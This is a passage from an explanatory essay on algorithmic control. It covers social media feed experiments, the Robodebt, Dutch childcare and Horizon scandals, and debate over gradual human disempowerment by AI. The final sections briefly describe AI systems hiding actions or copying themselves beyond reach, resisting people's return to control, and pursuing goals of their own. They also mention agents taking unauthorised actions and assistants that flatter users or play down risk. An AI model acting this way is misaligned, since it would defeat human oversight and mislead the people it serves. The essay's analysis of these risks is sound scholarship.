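Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimate that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. The 31% depends on the model's assumptions, while the 16% was measured directly. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The economists' original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), found that people are partly unaware of these problems, so some who would benefit from a limit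 may never ask for one.

The participants were recruited through Facebook advertisements during the pandemic, before short videos filled most feeds, so the estimate may be too low or too high for today's users. The experiment also can't show how much of the excess comes from ranking, because a chronological list of gossip could be hard to put down too. Ranking probably accounts for some of it, since people spent less time on Facebook and Instagram after Guess and colleagues removed ranking from their feeds.

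People can still benefit from something they overuse. Allcott and colleagues estimate that American users lose about $20 billion of value a year in total from overuse, but cite estimates that a single platform gives its users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. Cutting back improved participants' overall well-being only slightly and had no clear effect on depression or anxiety.

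Estimates like these assume that a person who pays for a product, or would need money to give it up, is better off because the product exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) show why that can be wrong in *Product market traps in social media*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake.

On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to deactivate their own accounts while everyone else stayed. They wanted $39 if the researchers were also asking other participants at their university to leave. But they would pay $24 on average to have every participant at the university leave together. Instagram users wanted $47 to leave by themselves and would pay $6 to have everyone leave.

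Both answers can be sensible, because a student who leaves alone misses the jokes and party invitations that everyone else sees, but nobody misses them if the whole campus leaves. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which many people feel pressure to use a product they wish did not exist. Their original paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), finds that the two platforms make students better off by the usual economic measure, but worse off once that measure includes the harm to non-users.

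The evidence for a trap is less consistent than the averages suggest. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for the joint break, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some may have wanted only a month's break before exams. On Instagram the order was reversed, with 46% willing to pay and 57% preferring a world without it. College students may also feel more social pressure than older people. Still, only 5% of participants wanted a world without digital maps, so they were not just expressing a general dislike of apps.

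A student in this trap has agency, since she knows what she wants and can delete the app at any time. But she lacks control in that she cannot get the result she prefers on her own. Better ranking might not help her, since a chronological TikTok could trap her the same way if all her friends used it.

### Buttons, switches and chosen feeds

Users can try to correct the software's predictions about them by pressing a feedback button. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that let them reject recommended videos. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing for the control group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube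 recommended similar videos.

"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. YouTube objected that it does not intend its buttons to block whole topics. That is reasonable when someone rejects one bad cooking video, but a user who never wants to see another video about dieting does want to block the topic, and the buttons did not reliably do that.

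Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick of the University of Michigan got a very different result with bots. Each bot watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly used a single kind of feedback. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage. A bot that repeatedly rejects the same topic gives a much clearer signal than a person who clicks now and then and keeps watching other things. So the button can work for a persistent user who knows about it, but 44% of the 300 American YouTube users the team surveyed did not know it existed.

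Watching different videos also helps users change their recommendations. The Brighter Side's *YouTube’s algorithm isn’t radicalizing people, study finds* describes a study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues in which bots switched from partisan to moderate videos. The recommendations beside each video became moderate after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly. Watching 30 ten-minute videos would take five hours.

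A simpler control is a switch that turns off personal predictions. Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as what she will like. The version without profiling need not be chronological. TikTok's shows videos that are popular locally and around the world.

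A platform can offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, as the law requires, and still make switching to it tiresome. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make that feed easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to stop the apps from returning users to the profiled one.

The experiments on chronological feeds give the best idea of what this switch might do. Users would probably spend less time on the platform, but they might see more untrustworthy content, and the results from X suggest that their opinions would stay the same. Users who want to undo the algorithm's influence would also have to unfollow the accounts they found through it.

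Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets users choose the formula itself. Anyone can build a feed, such as one that shows only posts about birds or only posts from friends who rarely write, and other users can add it with a tap. People have built tens of thousands of these feeds. In the scoring example, a user who dislikes a reply weight of 5 can pick a feed with a weight of 1 or one that ignores replies.

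She still has to trust whoever runs the feed she picks, and she may understand it no better than she understood X's. When Leonhard Balduf and colleagues studied Bluesky in 2024, a single outside service hosted most of the custom feeds. But she can switch feeds without losing her contacts, so no feed builder has much power over her. There is little evidence yet on whether people who choose their own feeds spend their time better or see more accurate news. Bluesky is also far smaller than X or Facebook, and its users may care more than most people about how feeds work.

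How many people use a control depends heavily on how it is offered. On X, where users had to leave the default themselves, 24% of participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues were on the chronological feed. The 89% who set time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues had first taken a survey that helped them compare their actual use with their ideal. The economists expect that just adding the tool to people's phones would have had a smaller effect. A platform that earns money from advertising has little reason to give its users such a survey, so regulators who want people to use these controls may have to require platforms to offer them and specify when and how.

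None of these controls would help the students who wish nobody on campus had TikTok. A student can retrain her feed, switch off profiling or limit herself to 20 minutes a day, and she will still miss what her friends share there. She and her friends would have to leave together, or someone with authority over all of them would have to restrict the app.

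## What happened when institutions trusted systems that nobody could challenge?

A student who dislikes TikTok can delete it, even if she misses some invitations, but she can't opt out of a government demand for money. If she can't show that the demand is wrong, a software error can force her to pay money she doesn't owe, or even get her convicted of a crime she didn't commit. Official inquiries in Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have examined three cases in which this happened to thousands of people. Only the Dutch case involved machine learning, while the Australian and British systems followed rules people had written.

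### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. But the tax office held only the total that each employer had paid a person over a longer period, often a year. From 2015, in a scheme Australians called Robodebt, the government used software to compare those totals with the earnings people had reported while on benefits. If the two did not match and the recipient could not explain why, the software divided the tax office's total evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

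Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. She reports all of this correctly. She earns 13 × $2,000 = $26,000 for the year. Averaging divides this by 26 and assigns her $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose for simplicity that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. Someone who earned $1,000 in a fortnight would lose $400 of the benefit. By this calculation, the government overpaid her by $400 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,200 in all, when she owes nothing.

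Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission into the scheme, explained on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits do not have stable earnings. Students are especially likely to get a wrong result, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

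Anyone who knew the formula could see the flaw, but to have a debt cancelled, a recipient had to show what she had earned in each fortnight, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. Government staff had previously requested such records from employers. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not answer the letters because of disability or distress. The scheme had markers to identify vulnerable people for extra help or an exemption, but the markers often lapsed.

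The government had plenty of warning. Its lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and by the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level. The government chose not to appeal, which could have produced a public ruling on the method.

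In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone and conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt based on averaging.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The paper adds that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for repayment, often through private debt collectors. In a later statement, the Prime Minister of Australia referred to more than 500,000 victims but did not explain how the government had counted them.

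### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards childcare costs from the tax authority. In the 2010s, the authority used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. The model learned from past applications and counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores.

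The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the institute found parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face some kind of supervisory action. That figure covers the tax authority's whole approach to fraud, not just the model.

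A high score only sent a file to an official for review, and what happened next depended on the law and on the official. The tax authority and the courts read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare bill lost the entire allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 of her own contribution had to repay the full €10,000. The highest administrative court abandoned that reading only in October 2019.

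Officials were harsh even where the law left them a choice. From 2012 they treated parents who had filled in a form incorrectly as fraudsters, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), and they considered dual nationality suspicious. They could treat families this way without a model. In 2014 they stopped the allowances of more than 200 families because they all used the same childminding agency, which officials suspected of fraud.

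The model gave officials a score but not the reason a parent had come under suspicion, and parents lost their allowance without any explanation. In 2019 some parents asked for their own files and received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The national ombudsman had already criticised the tax authority in 2017. He told a later inquiry that ministers and parliament could have prevented much of the suffering by taking his office's reports seriously, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023).

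A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part in the wrong done to parents accused of childcare fraud, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned the following month. A common estimate is that 26,000 parents were wrongly accused, and a second inquiry in 2024 put the number in the tens of thousands. That inquiry also warned that it could happen again, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

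### Horizon

Most British post offices are small shops run by self-employed subpostmasters. From 1999 the Post Office made them use Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the shortfall. It could also prosecute subpostmasters without going through the police.

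A bug that came to light in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015 shows how Horizon could make money appear to be missing. A branch was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash when the screen appeared to freeze, and the user pressed enter several more times. Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, so £24,000 seemed to be missing.

A subpostmaster could see that his figures were wrong but usually could not find out why. He had no access to Fujitsu's records of known errors, and he could not tell whether Fujitsu's staff had used their ability to change his accounts remotely. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that this left defendants with no way to prove in court that Horizon was unreliable.

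Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more Horizon data. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, the year before Misra's trial. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, the independent investigators examining complaints, and later spent more than £100 million fighting subpostmasters in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The public inquiry found that Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew about bugs in the version of Horizon that replaced the original in 2010. It also found that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction" that the original system's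 data was always accurate, as STV News' *Post Office Inquiry* reported.

In December 2019, a High Court judge ruled in a case with 555 claimants that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament passed an Act in May 2024 that quashed the convictions. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of convictions between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900. Many more people had lost money or their businesses without going to court. By the end of September 2026, the government had paid about £1.73 billion to over 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The Independent reported that the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

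### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Previously, Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on a document it had produced. Lawyers found this burdensome as computer records multiplied, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published by Bentham's Gaze. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, just as Horizon was arriving in post offices.

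The presumption saves time when the evidence is a till receipt or a phone bill. It did great harm in the Horizon cases because the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all the evidence that could have rebutted it. Misra asked for data she needed to show that the system was faulty, but she had trouble proving that she needed it without first showing that there was a fault.

In a statement reproduced by BCS, Britain's professional body for IT, the Ministry of Justice blamed the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which it said no change to the presumption could have prevented. This is partly true. Section 69 had been easy to satisfy, and in 1993 the country's highest court accepted a store detective's word that the tills in her shop had been working. A witness from Fujitsu could presumably have given the same assurance about Horizon. But non-disclosure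 was so effective because of the presumption. If the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable, hiding the error records would have weakened its own case instead of the defendant's.

The ministry asked for views in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), but in early September 2026 its web page still showed no outcome. Meanwhile, members of the House of Lords tried to change the law. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed in February 2026 to bring back section 69. In March she proposed a different rule, under which courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

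She withdrew that amendment too, because the minister preferred to deal with the problem through court rules. In the same debate Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, read out comparisons the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German systems must pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. He remarked that criminal justice in such countries had not stopped functioning, according to the debate record on Parallel Parliament.

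Progress on the court rules has been modest. In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The draft would encourage lawyers to comply with existing conditions for admitting computer evidence, but would not abolish the presumption. The committee was worried about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer had worked. It had planned to put the changes in the part of the rules on hearsay, but the next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, left that part unchanged.

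The committee's worry is reasonable, since a single prosecution may rely on phone records, camera timestamps and a breathalyser. Chakrabarti's March amendment mostly avoids the problem because it requires proof only when there is a reasonable challenge. Academics in the Probable Futures project suggest another solution, with light checks for regulated devices that follow fixed rules and much stricter checks for complex probabilistic systems.

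In the March debate, according to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could dispute a computer's output without proper access to the system that had produced it. A subpostmaster in 2005 could have told the court that he had not taken the money, but he could not have said which bug had made it disappear. A right to challenge the evidence would have helped him only if a plausible complaint had been enough to make the Post Office hand over its error records.

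### How much was the technology to blame?

An editorial in the Solicitors Journal, *Algorithmic power and the fragility of accountability*, warns that a decision by an automated welfare tool can feel "both inscrutable and unassailable" to the person it affects. Even a system that is easy to understand can be hard to challenge. Robodebt used a very simple formula, and it still took more than four years to stop it.

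Technical complexity explains almost nothing about Robodebt. It explains more about Horizon, a large network whose faults came and went, so even an honest investigation would have taken time. But Fujitsu's engineers had already recorded many of those faults. The Post Office had also blamed subpostmasters for shortfalls in branches that used Capture, an earlier and much simpler program that ran on separate computers. Lloyd writes in *Post Office scandal* that a 2024 report by the advisory firm Kroll found Capture was probably faulty too.

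The Dutch risk model was technically the most opaque of these systems, and it contributed to the harm by selecting whom officials looked at. If outsiders had been able to inspect it, they could have objected to the use of nationality years earlier. But even a perfectly fair model would have sent different parents to the same officials, who would still have demanded the whole allowance back over a small mistake.

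Secrecy did the most damage in the Horizon cases, where the error records could have cleared people. In Australia, the government was more secretive about its legal doubts than about the formula. Recipients could have read the program's code and still not known that government lawyers had questioned whether the debts were legal.

In every case the burden of proof fell on the person with the least information. Robodebt could hardly have worked if the government had carried that burden, because an average doesn't prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. With the burden reversed, the Post Office would have had to look for the missing money to prove it had existed, and sometimes there was none to find. Dutch officials would have had to show that a parent meant to cheat before calling her a fraudster.

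Complaints could have exposed the errors even without access to the software. When hundreds of people who do not know each other report the same impossible shortfall, the most likely explanation is a fault in the system they share. In Chin and colleagues' terms, these institutions had a way of sensing the problem but did not act on it. Each had a reason not to. The Australian government had promised savings from the scheme, Dutch politicians wanted to look tough on fraud, and the Post Office needed people to trust its accounts. So the institutions kept all the control over software whose results other people had to live with.

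### When software decides better than people

These failures don't justify going back to deciding everything by hand, because people are often inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombian asylum seekers in the Miami immigration court had an 88% chance of success before one judge and a 5% chance before another. A program that applied one rule to everybody would at least not make a refugee's safety depend on which judge heard her case, although a bad rule would then affect every case.

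A recorded rule is also easier to check than a person's reasons. An auditor could have tested Robodebt's formula on the example of the woman who worked for half the year and found the false debt in a minute. She could run the same application through a risk model twice, changing only the nationality, and compare the scores. She cannot do this reliably with an official, who may remember the first file. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues make this case in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). Such checks require organisations to keep the model and its data and give auditors access to them, which the Post Office and the Dutch tax authority were reluctant to do.

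Formulas also tend to predict better than experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts clearly did better in only a small minority.

The best-known study of this kind in criminal justice is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. When judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial, by law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will not return to court. The researchers trained a program on past cases to predict that risk from the defendant's charge, criminal record and age.

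Testing such a program is difficult because nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, and on some judges releasing more people than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the program jail the riskiest until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. They could then compare its choices with the stricter judges', because they knew how these defendants had behaved after release.

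In a simulation of the whole system, the program did better than judges. It could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Judges had released many defendants whom the program rated as extremely risky and jailed others it rated as safe. The researchers also found that the program could make similar gains while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

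These estimates assume that judges follow the program exactly, which they don't in practice. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly and that judges drifted back to their old habits within a few years. Kentucky's score was much cruder than the New York program, so her study is better evidence of how judges use scores than of how accurate a score can be. Judges may have good reasons to depart from a prediction, such as when a defendant would lose custody of her children if she went to jail.

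The New York study measured the average accuracy of predictions, not whether a defendant could dispute one. If a clerk has entered someone else's conviction in her record, even a program that outperforms every judge in the city will get her risk wrong, and she needs someone with the power to correct it before she goes to jail.

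## Could everyday dependence become a loss of control that cannot be reversed?

The Australian, Dutch and British scandals lasted for years, but in each country a court or a parliament still had the power to overrule the institution at fault. If the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is right, people could lose this power as AI takes over the work that gives them influence.

### How people could become unnecessary

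Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for the hypothesis in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has roughly four steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and consent. A government that treats everyone badly may run short of taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
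2. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply reduces the need for people.
3. Competition penalises anyone who keeps people in charge. A company that waits for a manager to approve every decision loses business to one that lets software decide.
4. Losing influence in one sphere makes it harder to correct the others. People without wages have less money to fund a campaign, a state that no longer lives on their taxes has less reason to listen, and media produced mostly by AI may persuade them that nothing is wrong.

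None of this requires an AI that seeks power, or a sudden jump in what AI can do. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, discussed the political consequences in an interview. According to Robert Wiblin's summary, Duvenaud considers liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete with other states, and he expects people to become "meddlesome parasites" in an economy run by machines.

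Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people intend, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes people much better at tasks where they can measure the results and learn by trial and error, so institutions increasingly pursue whatever they can measure. A campaign can learn this way how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count the votes, but it can't learn this way how to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might prevent crimes, or it might discourage victims from reporting them.

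Christiano expects that for a while people will notice such problems and correct the measures, but that the system will eventually become too complicated for them to do this unaided. They will then need more software, trained on more measurements, to find the faults. Social media feeds already have problems of this kind on a small scale. For example, Twitter's algorithm selected political posts that got reactions but that users did not prefer.

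### An AI that escapes is a different problem

Loss of control is gradual when people hand over decisions bit by bit and cannot get them back. It is active when an AI system works against the people trying to correct it, for instance by hiding what it does or copying itself to a computer they cannot reach.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event. Testing a model before its release could therefore miss the danger, because models that each behave well might together leave people with nothing to do. Most of the remedies in the paper apply after release and concern how society adopts AI and whether people's economic needs are still met.

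The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large international panel of experts published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it, but that they were improving in relevant areas. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely this outcome is. Later that year, AI agents took a series of actions nobody had authorised, some against outside organisations. These incidents are evidence about active loss of control, but they provide little evidence about the gradual kind.

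Dependence can make active loss worse, though. In the second half of his essay, Christiano imagines AI systems that gain influence by being useful and stop cooperating only when people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. How soon that happens depends on how much work people have delegated and whether anyone can still do it without machines.

### Do states serve people because they need them?

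Kulveit and colleagues support the first step with the example of rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from oil or other resources. These governments don't need their citizens' taxes, and many are autocratic. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The example may therefore support only the weaker claim that a state that doesn't need its people is unlikely to become democratic, not that an established democracy will stop serving them.

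Pensioners are another difficulty for this step. They do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners have working relatives and that they paid into the system when the state did need them. No democracy has yet had a population that was almost entirely unnecessary to its economy, so there is no historical case to settle the question.

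The second step requires AI to replace nearly all human work, including the jobs people would move to. When a machine takes over part of a job, the rest can become more valuable, as it did for Bainbridge's plant operators, who were needed most when the automation failed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* charts a path from widespread use of AI to people losing their jobs and being unable to afford basic necessities. The chart shows which links to watch, but it is a scenario, with no evidence that one link leads to the next. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and a government can give them an income.

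### What competition does to the cautious

The third step depends on how large the penalty for keeping people in charge is, and how long it lasts. Suppose cautious companies and automated ones each have half of an industry. The cautious companies let people decide and grow by 3% a year, while the automated ones grow by 6%. After 24 years the cautious companies' share has fallen to a third, and after a century it is about 5%.

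However, human decisions can sometimes help a company compete. A bank whose staff catch an expensive error may grow faster than one with no staff to catch it. Within a country, a law that requires every company to keep a person in charge also removes the competitive disadvantage of doing so, just as no airline loses business by paying for two pilots when all its rivals must do the same. Removing that disadvantage between countries is harder. Christiano expects that states that slowed down would quickly fall behind others economically and militarily.

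Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that this pressure is overwhelming. In his August 2025 essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that only a few states and companies lead in AI. They deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking an agreement, and governments can regulate the companies. One of Kulveit's co-authors has replied that even when all parties would gain from cooperating, they must agree on how to divide the gains, and often no division is obviously right. Arms control negotiations face the same problem, and states have sometimes overcome it. Neither side has estimated how strong the pressure would be.

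### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more general objection to the fourth step, in which each loss leads to others. He says Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out how people resist, by forming movements, going on strike, sabotaging machines and electing governments that promise to stop the changes. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička thinks fear of what AI might do could cause upheaval long before AI can replace anyone.

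This is a good objection to any forecast that people will smoothly become irrelevant. But some kinds of resistance work only while employers and governments need people, and gradual disempowerment would remove that need. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a conscript army can refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas a government with automated police doesn't have to worry about refusals. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, while AI still depends on many people to run and maintain it. It is harder to say whether people would resist that early, before most of them had felt any harm.

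### Who would own the machines?

Davidson's main objection is that people would still own capital. If human work became worthless, people would lose their wages, but profits would still go to the owners of capital, and AI systems could invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could quickly build more computers to run more of them, and competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax the wages and give the money to people.

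Most people own little capital, so Davidson expects wealth and power to become extremely concentrated, but he doesn't see why the owners of capital would lose control as well. He guesses that if researchers could make AI do what people want, the disempowerment of everyone would be about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. This guess comes from an essay he describes as rough notes after a couple of days' work.

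Kulveit replied that legal ownership is only as strong as the state that enforces it. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the king has little say in how the money is spent. Another defender of the paper added that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If everybody lived on investments or state payments, a single failure of the law could ruin everyone.

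The example of the king shows that someone can formally own something without controlling it. It is less convincing as an example of people losing power without noticing. Critics of the argument have pointed out that English kings knew they were losing power, since they lost it through civil war, an execution and a revolution.

Davidson also asks how the presidents of the United States and China or the heads of AI companies could be disempowered against their will if they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen and then prevent it. Kulveit thinks this overstates how much such people control today. He argues that the head of a large institution often serves it more than she directs it, and that an AI built for a government department would follow the department's interests rather than its head's. A co-author suggests that some leaders might knowingly accept being rich and powerful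 for life in exchange for AI taking over afterwards. Davidson had asked for concrete cases in which the pressure to do something harmful would outweigh a leader's wish to stay in power. These replies describe how leaders could lose power but give few such cases.

For most people, the disagreement matters less than it seems. If a few hundred owners and officials kept control of everything, everyone else would be in the position of the slave in Pettit's example, except that those in control would not need their work, as the slave's master needed his.

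Davidson argues that ownership also gives people influence over culture. AI may write most of the songs, news and films, but people with money decide what to pay for, and those who choose what is good for them will do better and attract imitators. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want. The research on feeds gives both of them some support. Changing a feed usually moves opinions only a little, but some students kept using TikTok while wishing it did not exist, so demand for a product does not prove that its users want it to exist.

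### Could aligned AI strengthen people's influence?

Researchers call an AI system aligned when it does what the people it works for want. Davidson argues that handing decisions to such a system could give people more control over what happens to them, because people are often selfish, badly informed or incompetent. For example, a voter with an honest, tireless adviser might get more of what she wants from the state. Davidson thinks refusing to hand over decisions to aligned systems could be a grave mistake.

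Wiblin summarizes Duvenaud as arguing that competition would produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned. Kulveit asks whom the AI would be aligned with. A citizen's assistant may truthfully tell her that a new policy will ruin her, but to change the policy she needs a vote that counts or a court that will hear her. If the government department's own AI serves the department, she is better informed but no more able to change the policy.

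Davidson and Kulveit disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Davidson believes gradual disempowerment requires AI that is somewhat misaligned, but not enough to seek power. He doubts this middle state would last, since millions of fairly well-behaved AI systems could spend years working on the remaining faults. Kulveit says the danger remains even with AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson still disagrees, so their dispute is about more than the definition.

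Davidson constructed what may be the most persuasive version of the hypothesis, to give the argument its best chance. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. Companies make money from AI systems that spend some resources on worthless goals of their own, and people get used to this. They come to think that an AI is entitled to its projects, and most prefer assistants that play down the risk, even though truthful ones are always on sale. People who object use AI less, so they own a shrinking share of the economy.

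That last detail fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that conversations in which Claude's users had apparently taken on a false belief received above-average ratings. But preferring a flattering chatbot is very different from giving up control of an economy, and Davidson says the scenario might be plausible but that he is not convinced of it.

### What would make withdrawal impossible?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People who have delegated a great deal may still have the right to take decisions back, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Their loss of control becomes permanent only when no realistic way of restoring their influence remains. Each stage needs its own evidence, so a yearly rise in delegation doesn't prove that people can't stop.

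People might be unable to stop relying on an algorithm because nobody knows how to do the work any more. They can usually relearn it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars and was later able to resume because there were still books and people who could teach from them. Rebuilding a profession might take 20 years, but the loss would not be permanent.

The disruption caused by stopping is a greater obstacle. A country that distributes its food with AI can't switch the software off for the months it would take to train replacements. It could withdraw one region at a time if somebody planned for it and the old system kept running meanwhile. Competition makes stopping harder, because a country that withdraws alone may be weaker than its neighbours.

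Dependence becomes strictly irreversible when something can stop people from withdrawing. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs would be powerful enough to stop them from going back. Nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI, and the AIs would not want people to go back. On this account, a gradual loss of control becomes permanent only if it ends in an active loss, in which the AIs resist, or if a small group of people uses the AIs to keep everyone else out.

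Davidson thinks people can deal with much of this when it happens, because a gradual problem gives them time to study it, they will understand it better later, and they could use AI to help. He concludes that work on sudden takeovers is more urgent. Christiano's essay gives a reason for doubt. People may never agree that things have gone wrong. Many would be getting richer, and the official figures would look good because the system had learned to produce good figures.

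Robodebt also shows that people can see a problem for years before anyone corrects it. But the Australian government did stop the scheme when it faced a court case brought on behalf of people with very little economic power.

### What the indicators show so far

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs because they have the best models and the strongest reasons to delegate work to them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" this work only in a limited sense, since people still supervised it. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who was leading, so errors in their ratings would distort the figure.

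The rise is very fast and supports the second step, at least within one company whose product is good at the company's own kind of work. But it is only weak evidence about control. A director who lets her staff lead a quarter of the projects still controls them if she can set their goals and cancel what she dislikes. Measuring control would require recording how often supervisors reject or redirect the work, whether they catch planted mistakes, and how much the company would lose by putting people back in the lead.

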